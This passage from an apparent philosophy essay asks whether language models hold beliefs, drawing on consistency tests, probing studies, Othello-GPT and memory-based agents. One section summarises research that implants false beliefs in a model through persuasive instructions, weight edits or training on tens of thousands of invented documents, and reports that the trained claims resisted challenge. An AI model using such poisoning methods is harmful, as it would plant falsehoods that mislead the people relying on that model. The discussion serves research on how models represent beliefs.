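P is the probability that the model answers yes. The constants a and b determine the value of z at which the model switches from no to yes, and how sharply it switches. Because b is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes yes more likely. The researchers estimated the constants from some of the cases and set others aside for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the model's answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

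For the most capable models, these predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95. A concordance of 0.9 means that when a model chose to screen one patient but not another, the prediction was higher for the first patient about nine times out of ten. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions.

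The researchers estimated the constants from two domains and tested them on the third, and did the same with the three ways of wording a decision. The best models remained predictable in both tests. For these models, the answer to one direct request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was worded as a bet than when it was worded as an equivalent rule. The strongest models hardly showed this effect.

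These results are good evidence that the best models' answers are stable across different wordings, but they do not show that a model stores a belief about the patient. The model had to give its reasoning before answering each question, so it could have worked out a fresh estimate each time. It might therefore have only a stable tendency to reach similar estimates from the same evidence. That tendency would be enough for belief on Dennett's account. Lewis requires an inner state, but an estimate in the model's written reasoning might count as one, since the evidence causes it and it then affects the decision.

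Smolin and Wilder tested only whether talk of belief predicts what models do. They write that a skeptic "could certainly accept all of" their results and still deny that these are evidence of belief. Block's lookup table would pass the test too, if its programmers had filled it in consistently. To rule out such a machine, researchers have to look inside the model.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

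Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, and it stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
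- **Use:** it guides what the model does.

Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a small separate program that they train to read a property from a model's activations without seeing the text. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested such probes on common facts and added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is close to guessing. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

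Adding negations to the training sentences does not completely solve the problem, because a probe might still detect what most people believe rather than what the model believes. Researchers can train a probe for accuracy only on sentences whose truth they know, and most of those are also easy to check online and widely believed. Coherence does not rule this out, because widely held opinions can also be fairly consistent.

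To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and observe the effect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known example from 2023, in which Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The model was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Even so, a probe could detect from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

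The probe alone didn't prove that the model kept track of the board, because the activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from it. So the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, for instance by changing the colour of one piece. The model's next moves then changed to fit the edited board, even when they were illegal in the actual game.

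Lewis's definition requires this kind of state, one that both responds to evidence (here, the moves so far) and guides what the system does. Othello-GPT also did equally well in a part of the game that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not just memorised games. Other researchers suggested in 2024 that it chooses moves from its representation of the board by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. It would be a poor example of a believer anyway, because it has no separate desires that could change so that the same representation of the board led it to try to lose.

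### Implanting false beliefs

More recent work tests larger models by giving them false beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 24 false statements, most of which they implanted one at a time in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The statements were of four kinds:

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
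| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

Researchers compared three ways of implanting a statement in a language model. The first was to put it in the model's instructions, worded as persuasively as possible. The second was to edit the model's weights directly. The third was to train the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the statement as true.

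The researchers then checked whether the model applied what it had learned. After implanting the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how long hot ovens last. Models that had received the claim through instructions or documents usually applied it, though less reliably when it was obviously false. Models whose weights had been edited to implant the claim mostly failed to apply it.

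The researchers also tested whether models would abandon the implanted claims when challenged. They told the model that its training had just taught it something false, asked it to find mistakes in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim only in their instructions often gave it up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and often argued back. Making a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer before answering (up to about 1,200 tokens) had almost no effect.

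This suggests a difference between believing something and going along with it. The instructed models acted on the false claim much as the trained ones did, but they behaved more like an actor who drops the role when seriously asked what is true.

Resisting an opponent's arguments may not always be a sign of belief, since a state that no argument could affect would be more like a fixed habit. But the models had been trained on 40,000 documents supporting the claim, and a cook who had seen 450°F in every recipe for years would not change her mind after four objections either.

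A model trained to believe an obviously false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. This seems to be an in-between case, since the model's state has some of the effects of believing the law but lacks others that matter just as much.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal activations to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge. When applied to the implanted claims, the probe usually classified them as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the claims were the most obvious falsehoods. It did so even for models that were given the claims only in their instructions. Those models often gave up the claims under pressure, so a probe's classification is weak evidence of belief by itself.

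For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model and added 20 that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about later events and three of the five about plausible earlier ones. The researchers warn that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that the probe can detect. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to traces of this difference.

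### Agents with written memories

A model that only answers questions has few ways to act on a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore focus on language agents, which combine a model with a program and files. The files record in plain English what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. In 2023, Park and colleagues put several such agents in a simulated village called Smallville. The program saved each agent's observations in a file called its memory stream and used the model to select relevant memories and write a plan for each day.

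One agent's starting description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents of the village, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence stating that the agent desires it. They argue that this satisfies Fodor's conditions for belief, because the sentences have meanings, cause behaviour and interact much as common sense expects. They think it would also satisfy Lewis's conditions, since the designers built the memory files to work as people ordinarily suppose beliefs and desires do. They concede that, on a theory based on human psychology, the agents might not count as having beliefs and desires.

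Unlike Othello-GPT and Block's table, these agents have separate records of beliefs and desires. If someone replaced the goal of holding a party with the goal of avoiding one, the same sentence about the date should lead to different behaviour. But the sentence can't affect behaviour by itself. In a file that no program read, it would be no more a belief than a printed weather report, so it could count as a belief only as part of the whole system.

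Agents that write software provide better evidence about action, because they work towards a goal through many steps. They divide a task into parts, write and test code, and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein raise three doubts about this explanation:

- Users set the agent's goals.
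- Each session starts without any memory of earlier ones.
- Training produces tendencies that depend on the wording of a request, and these may not add up to one consistent set of goals.

The doubt about goals seems weak, because employees also get goals from other people and then pursue them. The lack of memory limits how long a belief can last, but a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs during the day, and some products store notes between sessions. The last doubt is more serious, because if the agent's desires change with every new wording, the same belief could lead to almost anything and would explain very little.

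### Whose belief it is

Smallville also raises the question of what has the belief. The agents all used the same model, but one could have a record of the party while another did not, so the belief that there will be a party can't simply belong to the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes information in the weights, information in the text of the current conversation, and information that a product stores elsewhere and adds to the text when needed. So the believer might be the model, the model in one conversation, or a larger system that includes the information stored elsewhere. Some philosophers have also suggested that the believer is the persona, the character that a model takes on.

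Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each conversation creates a separate agent. One might want to win at chess and not care about poetry, while another wants only to write a good poem. This would explain why a model's behaviour varies so much between conversations. Alternatively, a single agent might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes give answers it does not believe. To support the second explanation, researchers would have to find beliefs that stay the same while the answers change.

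Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure part of the difference. For each of 30 cases in a domain, they had a model reason about the question five separate times. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers. They calculated how much of the variation among the answers to one case came from the reasoning:

share due to reasoning = variance between pieces of reasoning / total variance

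For the two models tested, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the share was typically about half. If a model came to treat a player as suspicious in one piece of reasoning, the answers that followed it tended to agree with one another more than with answers that followed different reasoning. But answers from one line of reasoning still helped predict decisions from another, so conversations with the same model had something in common. The figure of one half covers only variation within a case, not the often much larger differences between cases, such as a healthy patient and a sick one.

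On this evidence, whether a belief belongs to the model, a conversation, or an agent may depend on the belief. If training on documents implants a false claim, the claim affects every conversation with the model, so we can reasonably attribute the belief to the model. If the model reaches a conclusion about a werewolf in one conversation, the conclusion belongs to that conversation. A note about a party belongs to the agent whose file contains it.

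Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then predict what it will do by considering what the character believes, without supposing that anything actually has those beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that this works for a human actor because the actor has real intentions. An angry character sounds angry because the actor intends it to. If nothing behind the chatbot has intentions or beliefs, supporters of the role-play view need another explanation of why the predictions succeed.

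One possible explanation is that the model recombines fragments of human writing, like players in the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse", who each add to a story after seeing only part of it. This fits early models, which often changed character without warning. It is less convincing for current assistants, which keep a fairly steady character while searching the web or analysing a user's pictures.

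### How far philosophers take the evidence

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they find the evidence for beliefs and desires inconclusive. They worry most that the models' behaviour is unstable, and they call for tests of how much it varies with the prompt. Smolin and Wilder ran such a test. Their results remove much of the worry about single decisions for the best models, but do not show whether a model's goals stay the same through a long task.

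In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France, that it has a full set of beliefs, desires and intentions. They say their argument does not depend on functionalism. They also reject two common opposing arguments. The first is that a model is *just* a text predictor because it predicts text, which is like arguing that a banknote has no value because it is just linen and cotton. The second is that a model's mistakes prove it has no mind, but small children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have minds.

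These replies are sound, but they only remove objections. The positive argument depends on the starting observation, and anyone persuaded by the Chinese room will say that we observe an answer, not understanding.

Lin is more cautious and thinks that current models lack unified, human-like beliefs and intentions. He would reserve the word "belief" for carefully specified functional roles rather than apply it casually to anything that talks fluently. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that belief is a "shallow" concept, one that implies little about how a system works inside, while nausea is a "deep" one because it is tied to particular processes in the body. On this view, people could credit language models with belief-like states to a limited degree without crediting them with nausea.

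Lin's advice is the easiest to apply, because it specifies what researchers should look for. There is a reasonable case that the best models now have some beliefs under the conditions that Lewis's method suggests, though the evidence for different parts of belief's causal role comes from different experiments. Smolin and Wilder studied only models' outputs, and the Othello experiment covered one narrow task. If researchers found a single representation behind all 16 answers about a patient, and changed all the answers appropriately by editing it, they would have much stronger evidence than either experiment provides.

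### What the data could show a follower of Searle

Someone who accepts Searle's demand can accept all these measurements. Apart from small differences in rounding and the random choice of tokens, a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it receives, so any hardware that runs the model correctly will give the same results. The man in the Chinese room could also run the model if he had the weights on paper. With 70 billion weights, he would have to do about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, which would take more than 4,000 years at one a second, but a probe applied to his figures would give the same readings. Searle asks for a physical power that running a program does not guarantee, and an experiment that would come out the same on any hardware cannot detect it.

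The experiments still count against the claim, which a follower of Searle might make, that a model's inner states exist only in an observer's interpretation, because editing those states changes the model's moves in a predictable way. The researchers' choice of the label "black square" did not determine which moves the model made after the edit. A follower of Searle can accept this and say that the state has real effects but is not about a board or anything else.

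Experiments on a model's internal workings can make a follower of Searle less willing to credit it with beliefs. Searle said that we should stop crediting a robot with a mind once we learn that a formal program accounts for its behaviour. The more fully researchers explain a model's answers by its weights and activations, the closer they come to meeting that condition. For a functionalist, the same explanation may reveal the states that make up the belief. For example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two stored facts to reach an answer. A functionalist could say that they watched the model draw a conclusion from its beliefs, while a follower of Searle could say that they showed how it answered without having any.
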